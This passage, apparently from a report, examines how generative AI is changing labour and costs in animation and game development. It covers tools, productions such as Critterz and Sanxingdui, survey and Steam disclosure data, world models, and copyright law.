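Labour also takes up more of the budget in animation than in live action. An animation studio doesn't have to pay for boats and camels, as *Sahara* did. Apart from the voice cast, producers and computers, it mainly pays artists and technicians, so a tool that saves artists' hours affects most of the cost.

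The lack of footage also makes the task harder for a model. The voice is often the only recorded performance, so an animator or a model has to create how the character moves while speaking.

### Drawn and computer animation

In drawn animation, layout artists plan where the characters and background go. Key animators draw the main poses of each movement, and in-between artists draw the frames that connect them. Other artists clean up the lines, colour the drawings and paint the backgrounds. A film runs at 24 frames per second, but animators often hold each drawing for two or three frames, so a second of movement takes 8 to 12 drawings. Even at eight drawings a second, a 20-minute episode in constant motion would need 9,600 drawings.

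Computer animation eliminated much of this drawing decades ago. An animator poses a digital character, and software calculates the frames in between. The labour moved to building characters, rigging them (adding a movable skeleton) and lighting them. AI tools therefore threaten in-between artists and colourists in drawn animation, and riggers and lighting artists in computer animation. A video model that generates the finished shot skips all of this work.

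### What AI does in each task

**In-between frames.** The simplest software moves each point in a straight line:

position = (1 − t) × position in first pose + t × position in second pose

Here *t* runs from 0 at the first pose to 1 at the second. If an arm swings through a quarter of a circle, the formula puts the hand only 71 percent of the arm's length from the shoulder at the halfway point, so the arm appears to shrink. A generative model takes the two key drawings as its first and last frames and generates movement between them like that in its training videos, which usually follows a curve. It can still merge fingers, drop a line for one frame or make a hidden hand reappear at the wrong time. It may also space the movement evenly when the animator wanted a slow start and a sudden finish. The artist can then draw an extra pose in the middle, but this reduces the saving.

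A model colours a new line drawing by comparing it with a coloured one and matching the regions, such as a sleeve or a collar. It may swap the two sleeves when the character turns round, or miss a tiny region such as the white of an eye. These mistakes are relatively easy to fix because the character's colours come from a fixed list, so each region has one right colour.

An image model can turn a rough layout into a painted background. Because the background is a still image, it can't flicker, and an artist can correct an error once for the whole shot. Keeping a location consistent between shots is harder. If the next shot shows the same street from the other end, the model may put a door in a different place.

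**Rigging.** Software predicts where the joints belong and how strongly each bone pulls on each point of the skin. For a point influenced by two bones, the usual calculation is:

new position = w × (position if bone 1 carried the point) + (1 − w) × (position if bone 2 carried it)

A bad weight *w* could attach part of a sleeve to the ribs, so that raising the arm drags the chest along. Even with good weights, a wrist can collapse when it twists by half a turn. If both bones have equal weight, they place the same point on the skin on opposite sides of the arm, and the average of the two positions falls in the middle. Riggers add corrections for such poses, and bodies with tails or wings need more of them.

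Some models generate a character's joint movements from a written description or an ordinary video. The character's feet may slide along the floor, or its hands may pass through a table, but an animator can correct the joints one at a time, which is much easier than correcting a finished video. Recordings of real people are poor training material for cartoon motion, such as a squirrel stretching before it jumps.

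**Lighting and rendering.** A renderer traces random paths of light, which leaves grain in the image, and halving that grain takes four times as many paths. A denoising model trained on pairs of quick, grainy renders and slow, clean ones can remove the grain from new quick renders. It can smear fur or make it shimmer, but the studio can always render the shot again with more paths. A model can also suggest where to place the lights, though the lighting may look attractive in each shot without matching the previous one.

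Few studios publish how many hours artists spend on corrections for each task. Nik Kleverov, who is directing the animated feature *Critterz*, says in Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI killed the tool behind this AI film* that some shots took 1,000 generations to produce one that was "decent enough". Even that one needed finishing by hand with effects software. His team now needs about 5 to 10 generations per shot if it starts from a strong still image.

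At 10 generations per shot, each ten seconds long, the footage generated for a 1,000-shot film would take about 28 hours to watch, compared with nearly 2,800 hours at the old worst rate. Kleverov gives no figure for the finishing work, which may have fallen much less.

### What became of *Critterz*

*Critterz* began as a five-minute short in 2023. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E designed the creatures and their forest, and artists animated them with ordinary software. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* credits the short partly to an early version of OpenAI's video model, Sora, but this seems to be a mistake, since Kleverov says all the video work was traditional.

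The OpenAI-backed feature *Critterz* was meant to show that generative AI could deliver a commercial family film. The producers set a budget of under $30 million and planned to finish in about nine months instead of three years. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI backs "Critterz" to show generative AI can deliver*, about 30 people would work on the film and share in the profits. Artists' drawings would guide the models, and human actors would voice the characters.

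Thirty people working for nine months would cost only $2.7 million at $10,000 a month each, Adam Brennecke's figure for a game developer. Unless the real budget is far below $30 million, the rest would have to go to the writers, voice cast, computing and producers, so a small team doesn't by itself make a film cheap.

In March 2026, during production of *Critterz*, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Kleverov learned of it at about the same time as the public. OpenAI kept developer access open for some months, but his team had to decide whether to keep using a model that would soon be unavailable. The team began testing replacements and rebuilding, and in May it showed pieces of the film to buyers at Cannes instead of holding the planned premiere. Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that the producers were seeking a distributor and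 a new AI partner, and planned to release the film in the first quarter of 2027.

*Critterz* has therefore missed its nine-month target. The method could still prove fast, since even 18 months would be half the length of a three-year production. The delay also exposed a risk that conventional studios rarely face. A studio can keep old animation software running on its own computers until a film is finished, but a model on another company's servers can become unavailable before then. Kleverov compares switching models to changing lenses, because each gives a different look, and new shots may not match the old ones.

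Cheng (2026) reports in *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* that another company, Arcana Labs, plans to use AI only at the animation stage of its family feature *The Furry Wild West*. That could still replace a lot of labour, since posing and moving the characters is among the slowest parts of the work.

### Two Chinese productions

Chinese companies have released long AI productions. *Sanxingdui: Future Memories*, a science-fiction film about an ancient Chinese kingdom, opened in October 2026. *Hou Xiyouji*, based on an old sequel to the novel *Journey to the West*, began on Hunan Television and the streaming service Mango TV in August. Both imitate live action without using filmed actors.

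| | *Sanxingdui* | *Hou Xiyouji* |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 minutes | 30 episodes planned, about 40 minutes each; 5 shown |
| Reported cost | On the order of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) | About 900,000 yuan (about $130,000) per episode |
| Team | Nearly 100 people | Nearly 100 people |
| Time | Two years | Several months |
| Reception | 1.53 million yuan in nine days | First in its time slot at the premiere; divided reviews |

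The *Sanxingdui* team generated more than 1.2 million still images, or about 200 for every second of the finished film. A drawn film needs 8 to 12 drawings per second, though each takes far longer to make. Some of the team's images were wasted because video models improved so quickly that finished scenes began to look old and were repeatedly remade, according to 王 (2026) in *首部！国产AI超写实电影上院线了* ("The first Chinese hyper-realistic AI film reaches cinemas").

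王 estimates a saving of nearly 90 percent, assuming that a comparable live-action film would cost at least 100 million yuan. That comparison is hypothetical, and the reported cost is also vague. Ten million yuan spread over 100 people for two years comes to about 4,200 yuan ($600) per person per month, with nothing left for computing. Either many of them worked part-time or the film cost several times 10 million yuan. If it cost 30 million, the saving would be 70 percent.

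Audiences praised the bronze statues and ancient ceremonies more than the people. *上映3日仅收获百万票房，首部AI院线电影为何遇冷？* ("Why did the first AI film in cinemas get a cold reception?"; 孔, 2026) describes a scene in which characters hike up a snowy mountain in leather shoes and survive an avalanche with their clothes and hair unchanged. Elsewhere, a blank-faced character suddenly weeps without their eyes reddening. 孔 also complains that characters decide to go to the mountain and are there in the next shot, and blames video models that generate only 8 to 30 seconds at a time.

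The limit on clip length explains the inconsistent clothes better than it explains the missing journey. Each clip can look plausible without matching the one before it. But ordinary films also cut straight from a decision to an arrival, and a journey could be shown in ten short shots that each fit within the limit. The writers may have left out scenes that the story needed.

The nine-day takings come from 第一现场's *首部AI院线电影上映9天票房仅153万* (2026) ("First AI cinema film takes only 1.53 million yuan in nine days"). If cinemas kept half, the film had recovered less than a tenth of the lowest plausible budget. *The Reunion Journey*, an AI-animated film about two pandas released in February, took 15 million yuan. Viewers may forgive odd expressions more easily on a panda than on a human, although the two films also had different stories and audiences.

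The premiere of the AI drama *Hou Xiyouji* had the highest live ratings among provincial channels in its slot, according to 经济日报's *AI长剧首播，影视赛道变局几何* (2026) ("An AI drama premieres: how is the industry changing?"). Some viewers admired the images, while others found the acting stiff and the story slow. To keep scenes consistent, the makers put only one to three shots in each generated clip and changed the staging to avoid long takes, according to 刘's *90万一集的AI长剧，如何炸出芒果130亿市值？* (2026) ("How did an AI drama costing 900,000 yuan an episode add 13 billion to Mango's value?").

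One three-minute fight cost 30,000 to 40,000 yuan, against an estimated 4 million by traditional methods. That is 10,000 to 13,000 yuan per minute, roughly half the series' average, though the figure may cover only the cost of generating the footage. The lower cost fits the reported weakness in faces, since viewers have less time to study them in a fight. It also makes the fight a poor guide to the saving on a whole episode.

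Computing made up a fifth to a quarter of the series' cost, so people accounted for much of the rest. 新浪剧评社's *国内首部AI长剧《后西游记》有何亮点？* (2026) ("What are the highlights of China's first AI drama?") gives a production time of four months. If 100 people worked full-time for four months on the five episodes shown, the budget would leave at most 9,000 yuan, or about $1,300, per person per month. The reported cost may exclude some salaries, or some of the work may have gone into later episodes.

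Low-budget animated films can also succeed without AI. *Niu Lai*, a crudely animated homemade film about a baby cow, reportedly cost thousands of dollars and became a hit in China in 2026. Oman Observer's *Low-budget film sparks China box-office revolt* links its popularity partly to young people's rejection of AI and slick marketing.

### Does a generated film count as animation?

Chinese regulators licensed *Sanxingdui* as an animated feature because they had no separate category for AI films, according to Caixin's *Bona Film Wins Approval for China’s First AI Movie in Theaters* (2026). Mango TV sold *Hou Xiyouji* as a drama, although its makers filmed nothing.

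The Academy refused to consider *Gods Don't Give Gifts* for the animated feature Oscar, while its producer, Edward Saatchi, was offering it to cinemas as animation. About 31 people made the film, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). AI generated every image. The film is a set of short stories set on a dying Earth. This form suits current models because fewer faces and places have to stay the same throughout the film.

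The label can affect industry statistics as well as awards. If producers present generated films as live action, counts of animation projects will exclude them, even when the films replace animators' work.

### Netflix's plans for animation

Netflix tried AI backgrounds early, in the three-minute Japanese short *The Dog & The Boy* (2023). Its Japanese office presented the film as an experiment in response to the anime industry's labour shortage, and drew criticism for it, according to the news site Cartoon Brew. Backgrounds were a sensible place to start technically, but the industry may not be short of background painters, and a studio that saves painting time could still have to wait for key animation. Low pay and long hours may also cause the shortage, and using an image model will not improve either unless the studio shares the savings with its staff.

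Netflix's newer project, INKubator, is much broader. According to Automaton's *Netflix is launching a new animation studio specializing in generative AI*, the company set it up in March 2026 under Serrena Iyer, who previously worked on strategy and operations at DreamWorks Animation. Netflix's job listings called it a "next-generation, creative-led, GenAI-native animation studio". It would start with shorts and specials, aim for feature quality and later expand into longer work, using generative AI from development to post-production.

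After Cartoon Brew reported on the listings, Netflix described INKubator as an "artist-led animation incubator" that would develop new stories from its existing properties. It said films made at Netflix Animation Studios, its main animation studio, would still use traditional techniques.

Both descriptions of INKubator can be true, since a production is "artist-led" if artists make the decisions, even if the studio employs few of them and models generate most of the images. The listings are probably better evidence of what Netflix intended to build, because it wrote them to recruit people for the work and issued the later statement in response to press coverage.

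The promise about traditional methods covers films from one studio and does not mention series or animation that Netflix buys from other companies. As Lang notes, Netflix named no animated production among the roughly 300 titles on which it reported using generative AI, so the total is not evidence for or against the promise. Netflix could also reduce conventional work without breaking the promise by ordering a special from INKubator that it would otherwise have commissioned from a traditional studio.

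## Video games

Because players choose where to look, a game character has to look right from every side. Its skeleton must also work with the game's animations, and its movements must fit the rules of the game. A game engine, a program such as Unreal Engine or Unity, applies those rules and draws the scene.

### From a drawing to a working character

A game about sneaking through a harbour at night might need a guard who wears a long coat, carries a lantern and attacks with a spear. The table shows how she gets from the first drawing into the game.

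| Step | What AI can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Concept art | Draw many versions from a description | Choose one and settle what the back looks like |
| 3D model | Generate a dense mesh from the drawings | Separate the body, coat and lantern |
| Clean geometry | Propose a lighter mesh | Check the shoulders and knees, where the surface bends most |
| Textures | Paint colours and surface detail | Remove painted shadows and hide the seams |
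| Skeleton | Place the joints and attach the skin | Match the skeleton that other characters use |
| Movement | Generate motion from text or video | Time each attack to suit the rules |
| Setup in the engine | Write code for patrolling and attacking | Set the hit-boxes and test her among other characters |

When a 3D generator works from a drawing of a guard with a lantern, it may fuse the lantern to her coat because the two touch in the drawing. The model looks right, but when the player knocks the guard out, she should drop the lantern and leave the quay she is guarding dark. An artist has to cut the lantern free and rebuild the cloth behind it.

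The skeleton can cause a similar problem. If the studio's other guards share one skeleton and 200 animations, the new guard can use them all, provided her joints have the same names and similar positions. A rigging tool that adds an extra bone to her spine may produce a character who moves well on her own but can't use the shared animations.

An enemy's movements affect how hard a game is. At 60 frames per second, a spear thrust with a 12-frame wind-up gives the player 0.2 seconds of warning, which is too short for most people to react. If a motion model generates a more graceful 30-frame wind-up, the player has half a second and can dodge. An animator might prefer the slower version, but the designer would have to accept an easier enemy or shorten the movement again.

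How much detail she needs depends on how far away she is:

height in pixels = screen height × character height ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle))

Studios prepare simpler versions of 3D models for the engine to use at a distance, where the full model has more detail than the screen can show. On a screen 1,080 pixels high with a vertical viewing angle of 60 degrees, a guard 1.8 metres tall is about 340 pixels high at 5 metres and 34 at 50 metres. At 50 metres, a 50,000-triangle model of the guard has far more triangles than the number of pixels it covers. Ordinary software already makes most of the simpler versions, and some engines adjust the detail continuously, so generative AI can save little work at this step.

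Textures also use memory. A square texture 4,096 pixels wide takes about 17 megabytes at one byte per pixel. Thirty different characters with four such textures each need 2 gigabytes. Developers can't count on players buying better machines. GamesBeat reports that AI companies' demand for memory chips has pushed up the price of gaming hardware.

### Textures and levels

An image model can produce a convincing brick wall in seconds, but to cover a long street in a game, the image has to repeat without a visible join. It also shouldn't contain shadows, because the engine adds its own. If the model paints shadows as though the sun were on the left, the wall will look wrong when the player approaches with a lantern from the right. A game material also needs separate images that specify how rough the surface is and which way each small bump faces.

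Levels have stricter requirements. In a simple platform game, the longest gap that a player can clear between two ledges of equal height is

distance = running speed × 2 × upward speed ÷ gravity

A character who runs at 6 metres per second and jumps upwards at 5, with gravity set to 20 metres per second squared, can cross a gap of 3 metres. A generated ruin with a 3.5-metre gap may look excellent, but the player can't finish the level. Software can easily check every gap against this limit, but checking whether the level is interesting to play is much harder.

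Developers have used hand-written rules to generate levels for decades, and these rules can exclude gaps that players can't jump from the start. It would be sensible to have a language model suggest the theme and layout of a level, such as a ruin, and have conventional code place the ledges.

### Dialogue, voices and translation

Studios record most game dialogue before release. Text-to-speech is particularly useful for online games, which keep adding content. If an update adds 50 items and eight characters each need five phrases about every item, the studio needs 2,000 lines. A voice model can generate them in an afternoon, and at five seconds each, one person can listen to them all in less than three hours. These short lines need less acting than a death scene, but players may hear them hundreds of times.

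Generating dialogue during play lets a character answer questions that no writer anticipated, but nobody can check the lines beforehand. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who talked to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic changed the software the same day.

A character whose dialogue is generated by a language model can be polite and still mislead players by inventing facts about the game. If a harbour guard mentions a key under the bridge, the player will look for it, even if no designer put one there. Developers can prevent this by giving the model a list of true facts and permitted actions, and having ordinary code check each action. But every restriction makes the conversation more like one a writer could have scripted. Generating dialogue live also costs money for as long as people play, whereas a recorded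 line costs nothing more after the studio has paid for it.

Translation models have trouble with the fragments that make up much of a game's text. "Fire" could be a noun, a command to shoot or a button for dismissing a worker. Games also assemble sentences from parts, such as "You found [number] swords". Polish uses *miecz* for one sword, *miecze* for two and *mieczy* for five, so a single translated template will be wrong for some numbers. A translator or model needs the surrounding scene and the code's rules for plurals as well as the text.

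### Code and testing

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a project's files, run the program and try again if something fails. If a designer asked for guards to give up a chase after ten seconds, the agent would find the relevant code, add a timer and write a test that the guards stop on time. The test can't show whether a ten-second chase is exciting. Games are also harder for agents to work on than many other programs because designers store some of their decisions in 3D scenes and visual diagrams, though newer tools let agents operate the engine's editor.

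The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of the 36 percent who used generative AI at work, 47 percent used it for help with code and 22 percent for testing or debugging, or about 17 percent and 8 percent of all respondents. Programmers made up only 17 percent of the sample, so use among them could be much higher.

These figures probably understate current use. GDC published them in January 2026, and several respondents had to write in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the questionnaire didn't list it. The survey also doesn't measure how much time the tools saved or how many errors they introduced, and few studios have published such comparisons.

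Automated testing could save a lot of work because features of a game interact and have to be tested in combination. A game with 30 weapons, 20 enemies and 12 types of terrain has 7,200 combinations. Trying each for one minute would take a tester 120 hours, or three working weeks, while 50 copies of the game running at once could do it in under two and a half hours. Simple scripts can already do much of this. A model that processes the screen image could also play through parts of the game that no script covers.

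The program then has to recognise a fault. A crash is obvious, but a guard who walks through a crate may be a bug or may be behaving as intended because the character is a ghost. Human testers use their knowledge of the story to tell the difference, and they also notice when a fight is tedious. In November 2025 the Japanese publisher Square Enix set a target of automating 70 percent of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027. It is unclear from that figure how much of the remaining work would be the difficult part.

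### World models

A world model generates a playable scene one frame at a time, without the stored objects and rules of an ordinary game. The two methods differ in what they carry forward from one moment to the next:

Engine: new state = rules(old state, player's input), then picture = draw(new state)

World model: next picture = model(earlier pictures, player's input, prompt)

A game engine stores facts that are off screen, such as the number of coins in a closed chest, so a player who returns after ten hours finds the same number. A world model has to infer the contents from what it retains of earlier frames. Its output also becomes part of its next input, so a small mistake can persist and grow.

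In August 2025, Google DeepMind previewed Genie 3, which creates interactive 3D worlds. It runs at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. It uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each frame, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Users can type instructions to move the camera, change the weather or add characters while the scene runs. The model also produces sound, including characters' speech. A separate Gemini model monitors the scene and breaks complicated requests into steps, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026).

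| | Genie 3 | Genie 4 | Microsoft's *Quake II* demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | October 2026 | April 2025 |
| Length | "Minutes" | About one minute of interaction; a scene may stay consistent for two | No fixed length |
| Picture | 720p, 24 frames per second | Not published | 640 × 360, just over 10 frames per second |
| Memory | Up to a minute | Not published | 0.9 seconds |
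| Control | Movement and typed events | Movement, camera and typed changes, with sound | Game controls |

Reports differ on how long a Genie session lasts. Gangwar writes that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, but two minutes would be no improvement if Genie 3 already managed several. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives "around a minute of continuous interaction", which is the safer estimate of what a user can expect.

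Even short scenes contain errors. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some that viewers noticed in the launch videos. A castle tower changes from square to round, and a motorcyclist described in the prompt as bareheaded gains a helmet. These few observations of selected clips can't establish an error rate, but Google DeepMind also acknowledges that objects can change over time.

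Decart trained its Oasis model on footage of *Minecraft* and released it as a game. R&D World reports that Decart claimed a million users in just over three days, though many may have tried it once out of curiosity. Marble, from the company World Labs, instead generates 3D scenes that developers can export and load into a game engine, so it competes more with environment artists than with engines such as Unity.

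Investors took the threat to game engines seriously. On 29 January 2026, Google announced that American subscribers to its most expensive AI plan could try Genie 3 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The next day Unity's shares fell by more than a fifth, and those of Roblox and Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, also dropped. Because share prices depend on profits many years ahead, even a small chance that a prompt could soon replace a $300 million production could justify a lower price.

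Developers who doubt the threat from world models point out that a game has to save progress, count ammunition exactly and show two players the same open door. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several independent characters as an unsolved problem, and says that legible text often appears only if the user included it in the opening description. A game engine also runs on the player's own machine, while a large world model needs a data centre. If that cost $1 an hour per player, 100 hours of play would cost the publisher $100, more than the price of a $70 game.

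These objections apply to world models that work alone. Conventional code could track the ammunition and doors while a model draws the picture. The engine would still store the rules, but the model would replace much of its graphics software and some of the artists' work. Over the next few years, this hybrid is a more plausible threat to engine companies than a game that exists only as generated video.

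### Who uses AI in game studios

GDC asked respondents whether they used generative AI "as part of your job", so a producer who drafts emails with ChatGPT counts as a user just as an artist who generates characters does. The second column of figures shows shares of all respondents, calculated by multiplying each share of AI users by 36 percent, the proportion of respondents who use AI.

| Task | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
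|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | about 29% |
| Emails, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | about 17% |
| Help with code | 47% | about 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | about 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | about 8% |
| Generating assets | 19% | about 7% |
| Features that players use | 5% | about 2% |

Only about one in 14 respondents used AI to generate assets, and some of those assets may have been placeholders. An audio director told GDC that none of their studio's AI-generated material reaches players.

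Use of generative AI varies more by role than by age or sex. Among people in business roles, 58 percent use it, as do 47 percent of upper managers and 29 percent of the staff below them. At game studios, 30 percent of people use it, compared with 58 percent at publishers, support companies and marketing firms. An executive who judges AI by its meeting summaries may therefore expect more from it than an artist who has to repair the meshes it generates.

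Opinion varies by occupation in a similar way. Overall, 52 percent of respondents think generative AI is having a negative effect on the industry, 30 percent think the effect is mixed and 7 percent think it is positive. The negative share is 64 percent among artists, 63 percent among designers and writers, and 59 percent among programmers. Nineteen percent of executives and people in business operations see a positive effect. Respondents objected to the sources of training data, energy use and the risk to jobs, so a negative answer doesn't necessarily mean the tools work badly.

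GDC highlights a rise in the share of respondents with a negative view of generative AI, from 18 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026, but warns in its full report that changes to the survey make the years hard to compare. It added marketers, investors and other groups in 2026, but those groups tend to view AI more favourably, so they are unlikely to have caused the increase. Opinion probably worsened, though perhaps not by exactly 22 points between 2025 and 2026.

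The sample is also heavily American, with 54 percent of respondents living in the US and only 1 percent each in China and Japan, although China is the largest games market. The stated margin of error of 3 points covers only random variation, so it does not account for the underrepresentation of Chinese studios.

Publishers talk about AI differently depending on the audience. The South Korean publisher Krafton declared itself an "AI first" company in October 2025, and the head of Nexon said soon afterwards that people should assume every game company uses AI. Both were explaining their company's strategy when investors were rewarding ambitious AI plans. Publishers are much more careful on store pages, where players decide whether to buy. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the data blogger fragwyz found wording such as "Generative AI may have been used" and a note that generated voices were "disabled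 by default".

### What the Steam disclosures count

Since January 2024, Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports yearly totals from the tracking site SteamDB. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives a separate count that excludes adult-only games.

| Release year | Games with a disclosure (SteamDB) | Share (SteamDB) | Share (GaugeDB) |
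|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,215 of 18,409 | 12% | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 4,677 of 21,170 | 22% | 20.1% |
| 2026, to about the end of November | 12,311 of 29,554 | 42% | 41.0% |

The share of new Steam games that disclose generative AI use has grown faster than expected. In mid-2026, when it was about a third, fragwyz calculated that it would pass half in 2027 or 2028 if the trend continued. It reached 49.9 percent in October, according to 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* ("About half of new Steam games disclosed generative AI in October 2026", 2026). In November, when developers released more games than in all of 2016, it was 53 percent, or 2,790 of 5,253 games, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

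Steam's AI disclosures don't measure how much AI a game contains, because a game with one generated painting counts the same as one whose art, music and dialogue all came from models. Valve's rule applies to content that players consume, so a developer whose AI agent wrote all the code may have nothing to disclose. *Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) cites a survey in which 88.4 percent of game workers supported disclosure but nearly half disagreed with Valve's threshold.

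Coding agents may therefore have contributed to a second increase, in the number of games released without a disclosure. By fragwyz's count, there were about 1,320 a month in mid-2026, while Output Lag's figures imply 2,463 in November. The counting methods may differ, and some developers may have ignored the disclosure rule, but cheaper programming is a plausible reason so many more small games reached the store.

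The counts also change because some developers add an AI disclosure after release. Among AI-flagged games with significant revenue, fragwyz found that 22 percent had added the disclosure later, often around the time Valve rewrote its policy in January 2026. *Crime Scene Cleaner*'s was added 20 months after release. Part of the growth in the store-wide total therefore comes from better labelling of old games.

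Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) reported that visual assets were the most common disclosed use, accounting for 60 percent of disclosures. GDC found that only 19 percent of AI users generate assets, but the two sources cover different people. Steam counts every game equally, including those by solo developers who can't draw, while many of GDC's respondents work at large studios that employ artists. Steam's rule also doesn't cover emails and research, which are the most common uses in GDC's results.

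fragwyz compared 138 successful AI-flagged games, which had at least 1,000 reviews each, with a random 400 that had fewer than 50. The less successful games mentioned generated art more often (72 percent, against 57 percent). The successful ones were three times as likely to disclose generated voices (24 percent, against 8) or translation (18 percent, against 6). Developers who expect a large audience have more reason to pay for voices and translation, so this difference doesn't mean that adding an AI voice makes a game sell.

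Games flagged as using AI are only 55 percent as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which fragwyz equates with roughly 3,000 sales. The ratio hasn't improved in two years. Some buyers may avoid games with the label, but AI also lets people release games they would otherwise have abandoned, and many of those would have sold badly with any art. The comparison doesn't separate these two effects, and neither does Chen's report that games disclosing AI use average fewer positive reviews.

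Of 11,127 new Steam releases in one month, 83 percent never had more than ten people playing at once. GamesRadar+ overstates this evidence in writing that most AI games reach "an audience of nobody", because the total includes demos, add-ons and games without AI.

### *Clair Obscur* and *Arc Raiders*

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a French role-playing game, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated textures that its developer, Sandfall Interactive, had used as placeholders. Sandfall said it had missed them during testing, and replaced them within five days. In December the Indie Game Awards named it Game of the Year and best debut, then withdrew both prizes two days later. The awards' rules banned any use of generative AI in development. The organisers said Sandfall had declared none when it entered, but had confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used AI art during production.

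The generated textures were a tiny part of the game, and most players never saw them. The organisers' rule covered the whole of development, so replacing the textures couldn't restore the game's eligibility. A rule like Steam's, which concerns the content that players receive, would treat the corrected version differently. The withdrawal is also weak evidence of what buyers thought, because the game had sold 5 million copies by October, two months before the dispute over the prizes.

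*Arc Raiders*, an online shooter by the Swedish studio Embark, uses AI much more noticeably. Embark hired actors and, with their agreement, used recordings of their voices to generate some of the game's lines. This lets characters call out new items and places without another recording session. Eurogamer gave the game two stars out of five and strongly criticised the generated voices. Players had bought more than 12 million copies by January 2026.

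Those sales show that a game with generated voices can become a hit, but not that players like the voices, since people mainly bought *Arc Raiders* to fight robots and rob other players. Embark could test the effect by re-recording the same lines with the original actors, giving each version to a random half of new players, and comparing how many in each group turn the voices off.

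## Copyright law and audience acceptance

Even with its performers' consent, which Embark had for *Arc Raiders*, a studio that uses generated material has to own enough of the result to stop others copying it. It also risks being sued over the works used to train the model. Viewers have to accept the finished film too, and whether they do may depend on what they know about how the studio made it.

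### Owning a generated picture

American copyright protects only human authorship. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his software as its sole author, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him. Film-makers rarely claim that software is the sole author, so they need to know how much a person has to contribute to get copyright protection.

Copyright can cover generated output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). A person can meet this test by supplying a drawing that remains visible in the result, by arranging generated pieces creatively or by altering them. The Office doesn't consider a prompt enough, since a prompt such as "a castle at dusk" doesn't determine what the castle looks like.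 A work keeps its protection when AI is used merely as an aid, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* points out. Using AI to cut an actor out of the background is therefore unlikely to put a work's copyright at risk.

The table applies the test to common cases.

| Part of the production | What US copyright probably covers | Useful records |
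|---|---|---|
| Filmed actor in front of a generated city | The footage, and the way artists combined it with the city | Original footage and separate layers |
| Creature that an artist drew and a model rendered | Whatever remains visible of the drawing | Dated drawings and the model's inputs |
| Generated picture that an artist repainted | The repainted parts | Versions before and after |
| Picture made from a prompt alone | Nothing | Prompt, model and terms of use |
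| Film assembled entirely from generated clips | The script, and the choice and order of shots | Drafts and editing files |

A studio has to keep records of human work because it must register an American work with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement. The Office requires applicants to identify AI-generated material, unless the amount is trivial, and to describe what people contributed. Saving an artist's drawings during production is much easier than proving years later that they existed.

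Gaps in copyright protection may not matter much for a film. If a human wrote the script of a generated film, nobody could legally copy the whole film, even if some of its landscapes were free to use. Games are more exposed because players can extract individual files. If a texture came from a prompt alone, the game's developer may be unable to stop a competitor from using it.

The artist Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position on prompts. He won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with an image made in Midjourney, an AI image generator, and says he revised his prompt hundreds of times. He compares the software to a camera, while the Office argues that he is claiming expression that Midjourney created, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. A landscape photographer also chooses the viewpoint and the moment without arranging the scene. If Allen won, Nik Kleverov's team could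 argue that the 1,000 generations behind some *Critterz* shots were a form of authorship, though in the Office's view, picking the best of 1,000 pictures doesn't make someone its author.

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a blogger who had republished a portrait that a man made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that the man owned the copyright because his prompts, settings and later adjustments reflected his own aesthetic choices, and it awarded him 500 yuan (about $70). China and the United States both require a human author, but they differ over what counts as authorship. The judgment doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but on its reasoning the makers of *Sanxingdui* could own the copyright in individual images that the US Copyright Office would refuse to register.

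### Is training fair use?

To train a model, developers copy huge numbers of works, often without permission. American developers usually defend this as fair use, an exception to copyright. Grant (2026) explains in *Midjourney strikes back* that courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025, two California judges ruled on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. One found that Anthropic's training was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. But he did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The other judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales.

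In late October 2026, SAG-AFTRA and both branches of the Writers Guild filed a joint brief supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026). The talent agency WME argued that AI companies should be able to use creative work but should have to license it.

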